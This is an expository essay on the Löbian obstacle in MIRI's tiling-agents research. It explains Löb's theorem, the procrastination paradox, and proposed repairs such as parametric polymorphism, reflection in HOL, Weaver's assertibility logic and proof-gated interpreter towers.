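Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they built, and that principled reasoning with probabilities probably wouldn't run into problems like those in logic. One reason he gave was that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn intuitions like this into mathematics, and he pointed to the forthcoming paper on logical induction as a recent success.

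Soares said that logic was the easiest formal setting in which to study reasoners with limited powers of deduction. He was replying to an adviser who had written that MIRI expected good reasoning to be "meaningfully analogous" to logical reasoning, so that obstacles to proofs would also be obstacles for practical agents. Soares rejected that description and said the systems he had in mind needn't resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

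This makes MIRI's position easier to defend, because it no longer depends on a guess about how future AI systems will work. But it also removes the most direct reason to expect results about proofs to apply to those systems. If they resemble theorem provers no more closely than people do, each result needs its own argument before anyone applies it to a different kind of agent.

Soares also denied that MIRI wanted anyone to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers. The HOL project was partly a way to test ideas about self-reference by turning them into working code. It was also meant to encourage specialists in program verification to develop tools for systems that change, which he didn't think they would do otherwise. He admitted the follow-up work had been slow because HOL needed further development.

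### Do approximations inherit the faults of their ideals?

The adviser expected reasoners to use heuristics, which is the most natural reason for ignoring the subject. Soares answered that "if the heuristics are approximating something that wouldn't work", then they probably won't work very well either. He added that diagonalisation, which defeats a method by constructing a case that depends on the method's own answer, isn't specific to logic.

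Suppose a program asks a forecaster whether the program will print 0 or 1, and then prints the number the forecaster didn't predict. The forecaster will be wrong whether it uses proofs, a neural network or guesswork. So Soares is right that heuristic reasoning doesn't automatically escape the problems of self-reference.

It may make them much less serious, though. A forecaster that is allowed to give probabilities can answer 50%, and under the squared-error penalty used earlier it then loses 1/4 instead of 1, whatever the program prints. A logical inductor handles the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50p" similarly, by setting a price very close to 50p. An exact answer is impossible in both cases, but an approximate one does little harm.

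The argument also depends on what it means for an ideal not to work. Soares and Fallenstein had used chess to explain why ideals matter. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a position on the board, unlike a step in a calculation, does not determine what comes next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching the full tree of moves and replies. That tree is far too large to search, but the idea explains why searching part of it and estimating the rest makes sense.

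Perfect chess is unworkable only because it takes too long. A chess program plays better as more computing power brings it closer to perfect play. But if an ideal agent could never approve a successor, even with unlimited time, a real agent would get worse as it came closer to that ideal, because it would turn down more good successors. Soares's argument is plausible for ideals like the second one, but only if real agents are approximating them.

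They may be approximating something else. The early users of calculus found the slope of a curve by a method that seemed to contradict itself. To find the slope of *x*² at *x* = 3, they added a tiny amount *d* to 3 and divided the change in height by *d*:

((3 + *d*)² − 3²) / *d* = 6 + *d*

They then dropped the *d* and got 6. They had treated *d* as nonzero when dividing by it and as zero when dropping it. The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in 1734, and mathematicians took about another century to replace it with the theory of limits. But the answers had been right, because the method approximated a sound theory that nobody had yet written down.

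People's trust in themselves might be similar. It usually works, and it doesn't seem to be a rough version of a proof that their own reasoning is sound. It may approximate a workable way of judging one's own reliability that theorists haven't yet described. Soares agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, which suggests he thought so too.

A good ideal isn't enough either. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy gave the example of Q-learning, a common method by which a program learns how valuable each action is. It tends to overestimate these values. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, but the program's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The program uses the higher estimate, which is +1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The ideal of choosing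 the action with the highest value is sound. The error comes from using the same noisy estimates both to choose an action and to value it.

A later method, double Q-learning, corrects this by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. The adviser thought good research on reliable reasoning would usually be like this, finding and fixing a fault in a method that people actually use. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought the many researchers already in machine learning were well placed to do it.

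Soares's argument therefore doesn't show that heuristic agents will inherit the difficulties of proof-based ones. It does answer the adviser's objection, because we can call an agent heuristic without knowing what it approximates or whether that would work. Soares claimed no more than this. He wrote that there were plenty of good reasons to think the problem might not need solving yet, but that the use of heuristics wasn't one of them.

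## What happens when an agent tries to prove its successor safe?

An agent that acts only on proofs can't approve a successor that follows the same rule in the same formal system, even if the successor is an exact copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it builds successors that share its goals and its way of deciding, and those successors build similar ones in turn, like identical tiles spreading across a floor.

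Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced the paper, explains why the agents use proofs. Relying on tests would add a separate risk of disaster with every rewrite, while proofs add none if the agent's axioms are true. Yudkowsky also expected early rewrites to happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply. He conceded that the paper's logic was a poor fit for most of the world outside the chip.

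### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be the agent's formal system, which contains Peano Arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. If the agent finds no such proof, it does nothing.

The successor follows the same rule as its parent. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent first needs a proof in T that building it is safe. Since the successor affects the world only through its actions, the parent has to prove that all of those actions will be safe.

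Suppose the successor will control a tank of gas. The pressure is 5 bar, and the tank bursts at 8 bar. The successor can open one valve or none. Valve A adds 1 bar and valve B adds 2, so opening one would raise the pressure to 6 or 7 bar. The parent can check both sums and approve the successor without knowing how it will choose, because none of its options could burst the tank.

Suppose there is also a valve C, which adds 4 bar and would burst the tank. The successor will not open C unless T proves that 5 + 4 is less than 8, so the parent needs a proof in T that T never proves this. T already proves that 5 + 4 is not less than 8, so a proof of the opposite would make T inconsistent. The parent would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The parent therefore cannot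 prove that the successor will leave C closed, even though it knows that C is dangerous.

In such a small case, the parent can get around this. It could build the successor without any control over valve C, much as the last line of the medicine pump's program ruled out large doses. Or it could trace the successor's search for proofs. If the successor tries the valves in alphabetical order and opens the first one it can prove safe, the parent can follow the search until the successor opens A, and the record of that run is a proof that it does. Both methods require the parent to do the successor's reasoning in advance.

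Neither method is practical if each valve's effect depends on what the successor observes, because a successor with many sensors would leave the parent with too many cases to check.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a similar problem for an endless series of agents that all use Peano Arithmetic. Each can choose Continue, Quit or Explode. An agent considers pairs of an action and a payoff, from the highest payoff down, and takes the first action it can prove will yield at least the paired payoff. Ideally every agent would choose Continue and leave the next decision to its successor. But if the successor starts by looking for a proof that Explode has a high payoff, the agent can't prove that the search will fail, for the same reason the parent can't rule out valve C.

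### The missing step

When there are too many cases to check, the parent needs one argument that covers them all. The natural one has three lines:

1. If the successor opens a valve after some observation, T proves that opening it then is safe.
2. If T proves that opening a valve after some observation is safe, it is safe.
3. So if the successor opens a valve after some observation, it is safe.

The parent can prove line 1 by examining the successor's program, which opens a valve only after checking a proof. This is no harder than proving that the pump never gives more than 10 milligrams. The parent needs line 3 to approve the successor.

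The problem is line 2, which is an example of a reflection principle. A reflection principle is a statement, inside a formal system, that whatever a given system proves is true. Anyone who believes that T is sound will accept line 2. But the parent acts only on proofs in T, so it can't use line 2 unless T proves it. Löb's theorem shows when that is possible.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from another logician, Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence, which asserts that it is not provable, is true but has no proof. Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability has a proof.

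We can write □P for "T proves P" and use an arrow for "if … then". Line 2 then consists of sentences of the form □P → P. Löb's theorem is:

**If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.**

Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H. By Löb's theorem, T proves H, so H is true.

The proof of the theorem uses three conditions on provability, which hold for Peano Arithmetic and for stronger systems:

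1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can prove the result of any finite calculation.
2. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. To get a proof of B, we put the proofs of A → B and A one after the other and add B as the last line.
3. T proves □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, but as a theorem of T. T can describe the calculation that checks a proof and show that it would always succeed.

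The first condition does not mean that T proves A → □A. That would mean every true sentence has a proof, which Gödel showed to be false.

The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Since sentences have code numbers, Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is "If T proves this sentence, then P." The steps are as follows.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
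|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | How we constructed L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Condition 1 and line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Condition 2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Condition 2 and line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | Our assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is equivalent to L |
| 10 | □L | Condition 1 and line 9 |
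| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines show, without assuming anything about trust, that a proof of L would give us a proof of P. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, a proof of L would give us a proof of □L → P. By checking the proof of L, we would also get a proof of □L. Together, these would give us a proof of P.

Line 7 uses trust to go from "T proves P" to P, and so from □L to P. L is equivalent to "if □L, then P", so we have now proved L. Therefore □L is true, and P follows.

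The argument applies even when P is false. For example, let P be "5 + 4 is less than 8". If T proved that "if T proves P, then P is true", then T would also prove that 5 + 4 is less than 8, and the agent would open valve C.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. T proves that 0 does not equal 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1". This is the claim that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, in which case it is inconsistent.

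### What this means for the parent

Line 2 of the parent's argument covers every valve and every observation. Löb's theorem extends to general statements of this kind, so T can prove line 2 only if it already proves that every valve is safe after every observation. In that case the parent doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning, because no choice could do harm.

The parent only has to trust the successor's proofs about the valves that the successor will actually open. But to limit its trust to those proofs, the parent would have to work out which valves those were, which violates the Vingean principle.

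Adding line 2 to T as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because it creates a new system, and a successor that used this system would rely on proofs that the axiom doesn't cover. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one can use self-reference to write an axiom that covers the proofs of its own system, but that the resulting system is inconsistent, so an agent using it would approve every action.

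If T is sound, a successor that follows the rule is safe despite this obstacle, and people who believe that T is sound can see this. The parent can't prove the successor safe because it can use only what T proves, and T doesn't prove its own soundness.

### Suggesting actions and checking proofs

The simple agent does nothing unless it can prove that an action is safe, and it doesn't use probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares studied a more flexible design with two components, a *suggester* and a *verifier*. The suggester can be any program, including one that its designers don't understand. For each observation, it proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default action, such as doing nothing. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default.

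Suppose the default is to leave all the valves closed, with an expected utility of 50. The suggester might propose opening valve A, with a proof that this is worth at least 50. A bad suggester could waste time by proposing nothing useful, but it couldn't get the agent to do anything worse than the default unless T proved something false. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester provides the probable benefit, and the default and the verifier guard against destruction.

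To have such an agent approve a successor of the same design, the suggester must prove that building the successor is at least as good as the default. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, listed what it has to show. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show which things influence which others. Here one point in the diagram is the parent, and one of the things the parent can influence is the successor's program. T has to prove four things:

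1. The successor takes its own default action unless its formal system proves that another action is at least as good.
2. The successor's default is at least as good as the parent's.
3. Whatever the successor's formal system proves is true.
4. The parent's action will in fact install the successor.

The fourth requirement is unrealistic, since a hardware fault or a cosmic ray could interfere with the installation. Soares therefore replaced it with a weaker one, in which the parent includes the chance of failure when it compares the two defaults. For example, suppose the installation works 99% of the time and a failure leaves a machine worth 0. If the new default is worth 60 and the old one 50, building the successor is worth at least

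0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 0 = 59.4

The parent should therefore go ahead, even without counting what the new suggester might add. Soares argued that an agent could prove facts like these in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build other robots.

So the design handles uncertainty about the world, but the third requirement is still a reflection principle. If the parent and the successor use the same system, Löb's theorem applies as before. Fallenstein and Soares point out the absurd consequence that T would have to prove that every action, in every situation, is at least as good as the successor's default. If the default is to do nothing, doing nothing would have to be the worst possible policy.

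### Gödel machines and unchanged agents

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also faces the obstacle. They treat it as a suggester and verifier that by default leaves itself unchanged and keeps searching. The machine can't prove that a rewritten version using the same axioms would produce reliable proofs.

Another difficulty is that the machine must prove that switching now is worth strictly more than searching for longer, which requires an upper limit on what further searching could achieve. If its axioms were inconsistent, its searcher could "prove" that any rewrite was useful, and might happen to pick the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent.

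In the earlier example, a rewrite let the machine make 19,980 attempts at a task instead of 10,000. But 10,000 is the total for a machine that never rewrites itself, and this machine cannot prove that it isn't about to adopt some other rewrite that would allow even more attempts. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can never prove that an action is strictly better than its default. This seems slightly too strong. If an opportunity is about to disappear, and nothing the machine did later could make up for missing it, the machine can prove that it should act now, whatever its searcher might find.

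The obstacle can also affect an agent that never modifies itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, keeping the same code is one way of choosing a successor. An agent whose plan depends on its own later decisions has to show that those decisions will be good, and its later self uses the same formal system.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't affect every program. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's post asked why a pocket calculator, which changes its memory with every key press, doesn't run into it. A calculator avoids the obstacle because it never has to justify what it will do next. One commenter noted that designers usually build agents that don't reason about how they will change, but expected sufficiently sophisticated agents to do so. For example, such an agent might gather information because it expected to use it well, but it would face the obstacle only if it insisted on proving that it would.

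### A successor with a weaker system

Löb's theorem restricts what a formal system T can prove about its own proofs, but it doesn't prevent a stronger system from proving that T is sound. The simplest way around this limit is for each agent to build a successor that uses a weaker system than its own.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of this kind, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed earlier. It starts with T₀, which is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. T₁ has the same axioms, plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. All these systems are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which mathematicians usually also assume when they show that ZFC is consistent.

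An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. Line 2 of its argument is now "if T₆ proves that opening a valve is safe, it is safe", which follows from the axioms of T₇. The successor can approve another agent that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Each step down also leaves the agent able to prove fewer theorems. This is easiest to see if the chain starts with Peano Arithmetic instead of ZFC. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described sequences of whole numbers that grow enormously before they shrink. One begins with 4, which we write as 2². Replacing each 2 with a 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. We write 26 using powers of 3, as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, replace each 3 with a 4 to get 42, and subtract 1 to get 41. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually falls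 to 0, but the number of steps this one takes has more than 100 million digits.

For any particular starting number, Peano Arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0. But in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it can't prove this for *all* starting numbers. The next system in the chain can, because it proves that Peano Arithmetic has a proof for each starting number, and its axioms let it conclude that what those proofs show is true. So an agent that used the stronger system could prove that a program for calculating Goodstein's sequences always stops, while the successor it built could not. This is backwards if the successor is supposed to be more capable. With ZFC at the bottom of the chain, the theorems the successor couldn't prove would concern much more remote questions, and it might still be faster or better informed in every way that mattered.

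Starting higher up only delays the end. An agent whose system includes T₁, T₂, T₃ and all the others can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but it has to choose which. If it chooses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, there can be only a million further rewrites. Logicians can extend the chain beyond all the systems with finite numbers, but any descent still ends after finitely many steps. Fallenstein and Soares thought this solution unsatisfactory, and researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the weakening.

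### Why not use a very long chain?

The Open Philanthropy adviser who expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners thought MIRI was overlooking easier solutions. An agent could have as many levels of trust as it would ever need, or a modular structure that would let it improve some of its parts as long as they kept "relatively weak properties".

Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help with this problem. He didn't explain why, but the tank example suggests a reason. A parent can safely replace a part if all that matters is a simple limit on the part's output, because it can prove that the limit holds without trusting anyone's proofs. But when it replaces the part that uses proofs to decide which valves to open, it needs line 2 again.

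The suggestion to use a long chain is harder to dismiss. Seven levels are too few, but if Christiano was right to expect tens of large changes, a hundred would be enough. If the agent had to justify its own continued operation a thousand times a second, a billion levels would last less than 12 days. But a short program can generate the axioms from the number of levels, so the designers could just as easily start with 10¹⁰⁰ levels, which would last about 3 × 10⁸⁹ years.

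Soares accepted that finite chains help "in a sense", but MIRI had no proof-based agents it wanted to run. It wanted to know why its best models of abstract reasoning fail when used to describe themselves.

A long chain leaves that question open. The designers of an agent that uses T₇ believe that T₀ is sound, and that a sound system stays sound when they add the statement that its proofs can be trusted. So they conclude that T₁ is sound, then T₂, and so on for every system in the chain. The agent can't follow this argument as far as T₇, because it would then be proving that its own system is sound. It can approve a successor that uses T₆ but not one that uses T₇, although its designers have the same reason to trust both.

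## Which repairs work within logic, and what do they cost?

The Löbian obstacle makes an agent refuse good successors. A repair that simply let the agent trust its successors more could cause the opposite problem, where every agent leaves a task to a later one and the task never gets done. Fallenstein and Soares found that naive approaches in their model made one mistake or the other. The better repairs avoid both, at least for some goals, mostly by requiring the agent to prove less or by adding an assumption that it can't prove.

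### The button that nobody presses

Suppose that a different agent is in charge each day, and that they all want someone to press a certain button, no matter when. Each agent can press the button or build a successor and leave the button to it. Pressing takes a little effort, so an agent first looks for a proof that it can wait. Suppose also that each agent accepts whatever its successor proves. Today's agent can then argue:

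1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. It will wait only if it has proved that someone will press the button later.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So someone will press the button after today, and today's agent can wait.

Every later agent can use the same argument. The result is the procrastination paradox, in which no agent ever presses the button, although each has proved that some agent will.

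The paradox disappears if there is a last day. The last agent has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to wait. In an endless chain, each agent's conclusion depends on the next agent's, and there is no last agent to make those conclusions true.

If all the agents use one system that proves its own soundness, Löb's theorem makes that system inconsistent, so it is no surprise that they go wrong. The agents could instead use an endless series of systems, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which proves the soundness of the next one but not its own. However, *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which implies that no system in such a series is sound.

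The button shows why. Suppose agent *n* uses Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. Inside Tₙ, assume that no later agent presses the button. Then agent *n* + 1 doesn't press it, so Tₙ₊₁ must prove that some agent after *n* + 1 will. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so a later agent does press the button, which contradicts the assumption. Tₙ therefore proves that a later agent will press the button, and agent *n* waits. The same is true for every *n*, so nobody presses the button and every system in the series has proved something false.

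The systems may still be consistent. If so, they have models, meaning structures in which all their axioms are true, but the theorem shows that these models are all *nonstandard*. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In such a model, someone does press the button, but on a day numbered by one of the extra numbers, after every day the agents could count to.

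### A promise that counts down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling included a repair by Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism. It adds a symbol, κ, to the agent's formal system T. The symbol stands for a whole number, but no axiom specifies which one. For every statement P(κ), T then has this reflection principle:

**If κ > 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).**

In the gas tank example, let P(κ) be "the tank will not burst in the next κ days". The successor acts only after proving in T that the tank will then survive for κ days. From this, the parent can conclude only that the tank will survive for κ − 1 days after the successor takes over. Building the successor takes another day, during which the valves stay closed, so the total is the κ days that the parent has to prove. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The successor can approve another agent in the same way, and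 no agent needs a weaker system than its parent's.

We can check that T is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so everything T proves is true. If κ is 1, the new axioms require only that everything T proves is true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. So everything T proves is also true when κ is 1, and by the same reasoning when κ is 2, and so on. People can conclude from this that the tank will survive for a million days, or any other number. As with the chain of systems, the agent can't complete the argument.

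The subtraction also limits what an agent can conclude from another agent's proof. T can prove that if κ > 0, then T is consistent. If an agent knows only that its successor has proved this, it can conclude that T is consistent if κ > 1, and the threshold rises by one with each further agent that relays the result.

The button is a harder case, because "someone will press the button eventually" doesn't contain κ. If the successor proves this sentence, the parent learns only that someone will press the button *if κ > 0*. The parent can't remove the condition, so it presses the button itself instead of leaving it to its successor. This prevents procrastination, but it also prevents the agent from delegating any goal without a deadline, even to a successor that would certainly achieve it.

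### Trust based on very large sets

Fallenstein and Soares worked on a related method, model polymorphism, which bases the countdown on assumptions about infinite sets. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic.

They first had to justify a reflection principle, "if HOL proves P, then P". Anything HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. So if we can build a model whose objects match the things P is about, a proof of P shows that P is true in the model and therefore true outside it. Their software proves this match, starting with the smallest parts of P and working upwards. The software consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

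The model needs a set larger than any that HOL can prove to exist, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size that can't be reached from below. Collecting all the subsets of a finite set, or combining finitely many finite sets, only gives another finite set, so these methods never produce an infinite one. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is out of reach in the same way, even starting from smaller infinite sets.

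This assumption justifies trust only in proofs that don't use it. To trust proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal, we have to assume two, and to trust proofs that assume two, we have to assume three. So far, this is like the chain of weaker and weaker systems.

Model polymorphism keeps the chain from running out. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any versions it permits, will behave safely for *t* updates. Before installing *v*, the system demands a proof in HOL of this sentence:

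For every *t*, if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*).

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle states that if HOL proves this sentence, then:

For every *t*, if there are *t* + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*).

So the current version has to assume one more cardinal than the new version did. But installing *v* is itself an update, so if every version that the current one permits is safe for *t* updates, the current version is safe for *t* + 1. Each extra cardinal therefore extends the safety proof by one update. For example, three cardinals are enough to show that the first version is safe for three updates, because two are enough to show that the second is safe for the remaining two. Once the designers have proved that the first version behaves safely before any updates, that version meets the same requirement it sets for its successors.

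To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, the designers have to believe that there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals for every *t*. If only five existed, the proofs would guarantee nothing after the fifth update. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that assuming a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members, lets them build a model in which the designers' belief is true. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it is a strong one to need for protecting a file.

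A simpler operating system could manage with much less. It would demand a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and would compare the two programs to make sure that the code for checking proofs and installing updates had not changed. The designers would then have to establish only once that the checker works and that its logic is sound. *The larger assumptions are the price of being able to change the checker.*

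Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying system to future work. They also suggested a version of HOL that could extend itself, and compared it to Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its whole proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could prove. The self-extending HOL would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so the new checker could be stronger than the old one.

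A maker needs reflection because it must approve a successor before seeing the successor's proofs, and faster proof-checking doesn't help with that. It isn't clear that reflection is also needed by people who write proofs. Harrison (1995), who was concerned with how quickly people could prove theorems, argued in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* that nobody had adequately shown reflection to be useful in practice, because ordinary methods were efficient enough for most proofs.

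### Changing what counts as permission

The parent could not infer P from "T proves P." Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, does not add this inference to the logic but lets the agent act as though it were valid.

Weaver's logic adds the idea that a statement is *assertible*, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. It has an axiom that if P is true, then P is assertible, but no axiom for the converse. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but not that they are all true. He then gives the agent a rule that whenever a proof of P would permit an action, a proof that P is assertible permits it too.

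Suppose an agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved P. An ordinary proof-based agent can't act on the report, even if it knows the assistant never makes mistakes. It has to ask for the proof and check every line. Weaver's agent can act immediately, because it knows whatever the system proves is assertible.

A cruder rule that accepted "P is provable" in place of P would also work here, but it would fail if the agent had proved only that P is true or provable, without knowing which. In Weaver's logic, P is assertible in either case. If P is true, this follows from the axiom, and if P is provable, it follows because all theorems are assertible.

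Weaver has to give up two familiar principles. One is that whatever is assertible is true. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, contradicting L, so L is false. That alone is not a contradiction, but if everything assertible were true, then L, being false, would not be assertible, which would make L true as well.

The other is the law of excluded middle, that for any statement P, either P or not-P. Weaver gives this up for statements about assertibility, because keeping it would make a contradiction assertible. His agent therefore can't argue, "Either this is assertible or it isn't, and we are safe in both cases." But he proves that if the original system is sound, the new one never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. So the agent's new rule won't lead it to act on false arithmetic.

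A successor that acts for itself is harder to justify than an assistant that only reports, because the parent has to approve in advance whatever the successor might prove, rather than one particular statement. Weaver's solution uses layers of assertibility, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". The parent demands a proof that its action will make the goal assertible κ₁ layers deep, its successor demands κ₂ layers, and so on, with each number one less than the one before. Relying on the successor's proof adds one layer, so the parent gets exactly the κ₁ layers it needs.

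If the chain never ends, κ₁ has to be larger than every ordinary whole number. The axioms about these numbers are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those. But all the axioms together can be true only in a nonstandard model. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. He thought that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions also had a "nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. His solution doesn't prevent procrastination either, because it only requires the successor to take some action, and building another successor counts as one.

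### Asking for a weaker proof

Some later proposals do change the problem. *Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, suggests that a program can approve itself in simple cases by proving that future safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. In the tank example, the parent would only have to prove that its successor never opens a valve without first proving that this is safe, and the parent can already prove that. People who believe that T is sound can then conclude for themselves that the tank is safe. The post says that the idea isn't new and that the result will be brittle.

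An older post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, compares the successor with its parent. A program X accepts a successor Y if Peano Arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts an exact copy of itself, because the copy can't lose in fewer steps than the original. It also accepts any program that Peano Arithmetic proves will never lose.

We can show, one step at a time, that this rule is safe. Suppose X's own first move doesn't lose. Then Y can't lose in one step, as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound. X hands over to Y after its first move, so X can't lose in two steps. Then Y can't lose in two steps either, so X can't lose in three, and so on. X never has to prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, because only the people who trust X use that assumption.

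This rule is attractive for avoiding disasters, but it doesn't help with the button. Without a deadline, an agent that waits forever never reaches a step at which it has lost.

### Giving up a condition behind Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem depends on three conditions, so another approach is to look for a kind of reasoning that fails at least one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to describe rational agents.

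Many of these logics include *positive introspection*, meaning that an agent that believes P also believes that it believes P. This plays the same role as the third condition on provability, that if T proves A, then T proves that it proves A. Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of belief become inconsistent if an agent has positive introspection, never believes a contradiction, and can think about sentences that refer to themselves.

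He therefore offers two logics without positive introspection. In the first, an agent believes P only if it doesn't believe that it doesn't know P. In the second, which is weaker, it believes P only if it doesn't *know* that it doesn't know P. In both, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. This makes planning harder, because an agent that plans often has to predict its later choices from its current beliefs.

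An agent that relies on formal proofs can't make this trade. The third condition holds for Peano Arithmetic and stronger systems, so the designers can't leave it out.

Ahrenbach's logics also have a problem of their own. Both keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D. That is D itself, so we have proved D. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows D, which is a contradiction.

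The logician Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. The argument never uses positive introspection, so dropping that principle doesn't block it. The axioms Ahrenbach lists are consistent by themselves, but adding D makes them inconsistent, and he argues that any realistic agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences. His logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they don't make it safe for an agent to reason about its own knowledge.

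### Believing in the logic from outside

A more radical suggestion is that nothing needs repairing. Anyone who applies a logic to the world already assumes that it is sound. A chess program uses the rules it was given but contains no statement that they are the right ones. Similarly, an agent might reason in a formal system L while believing, outside L, that L is sound. It would then have as much reason to accept a successor's proof in L as one of its own.

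Supporters of this view can point out that soundness is about how L's sentences relate to the world. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski showed that systems like Peano Arithmetic can't define truth for their own sentences. Leaving the belief out of the formal system might therefore seem natural.

If the belief that L is sound has no effect on the agent's choices, the agent acts only on proofs in L and refuses to build the successor, just as before. If the belief does affect its choices, the agent is in effect using a larger system, L′, which consists of L and the claim that L is sound. Tarski also showed how a larger system can define truth for a smaller one, so we can write L′ down. The agent can now trust a successor that relies on L, but it still can't trust one that relies on L′, as it does itself, so the original problem recurs for L′.

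The successor's other beliefs may not matter if it acts only on proofs in L and never has to build an agent of its own. But if it does have to build one, it will need the outside belief for the same reason its parent did. The parent then has to trust a successor that acts on L′, and L′ doesn't prove its own soundness.

### Making every change carry a proof

The LessWrong post *Seeking collaborators* argues that it is better to prove some safety properties of the whole system, including that those properties will persist, than to try to prove every action safe. Amin's 2026 proposal for self-modifying programs takes the whole-system approach.

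Its setting is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The user's program runs on one interpreter, which runs on a second, and so on. A program can change the interpreter that is running it. Researchers built languages that work this way from the 1980s onwards, but found it very hard to prove anything about a program that could change the meaning of its own instructions.

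Amin places a gate between each level and the next. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but the proposal must come with a proof that the change satisfies the gate's policy. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof. A program can also propose a change to the policy, but that proposal must pass the gate one level up.

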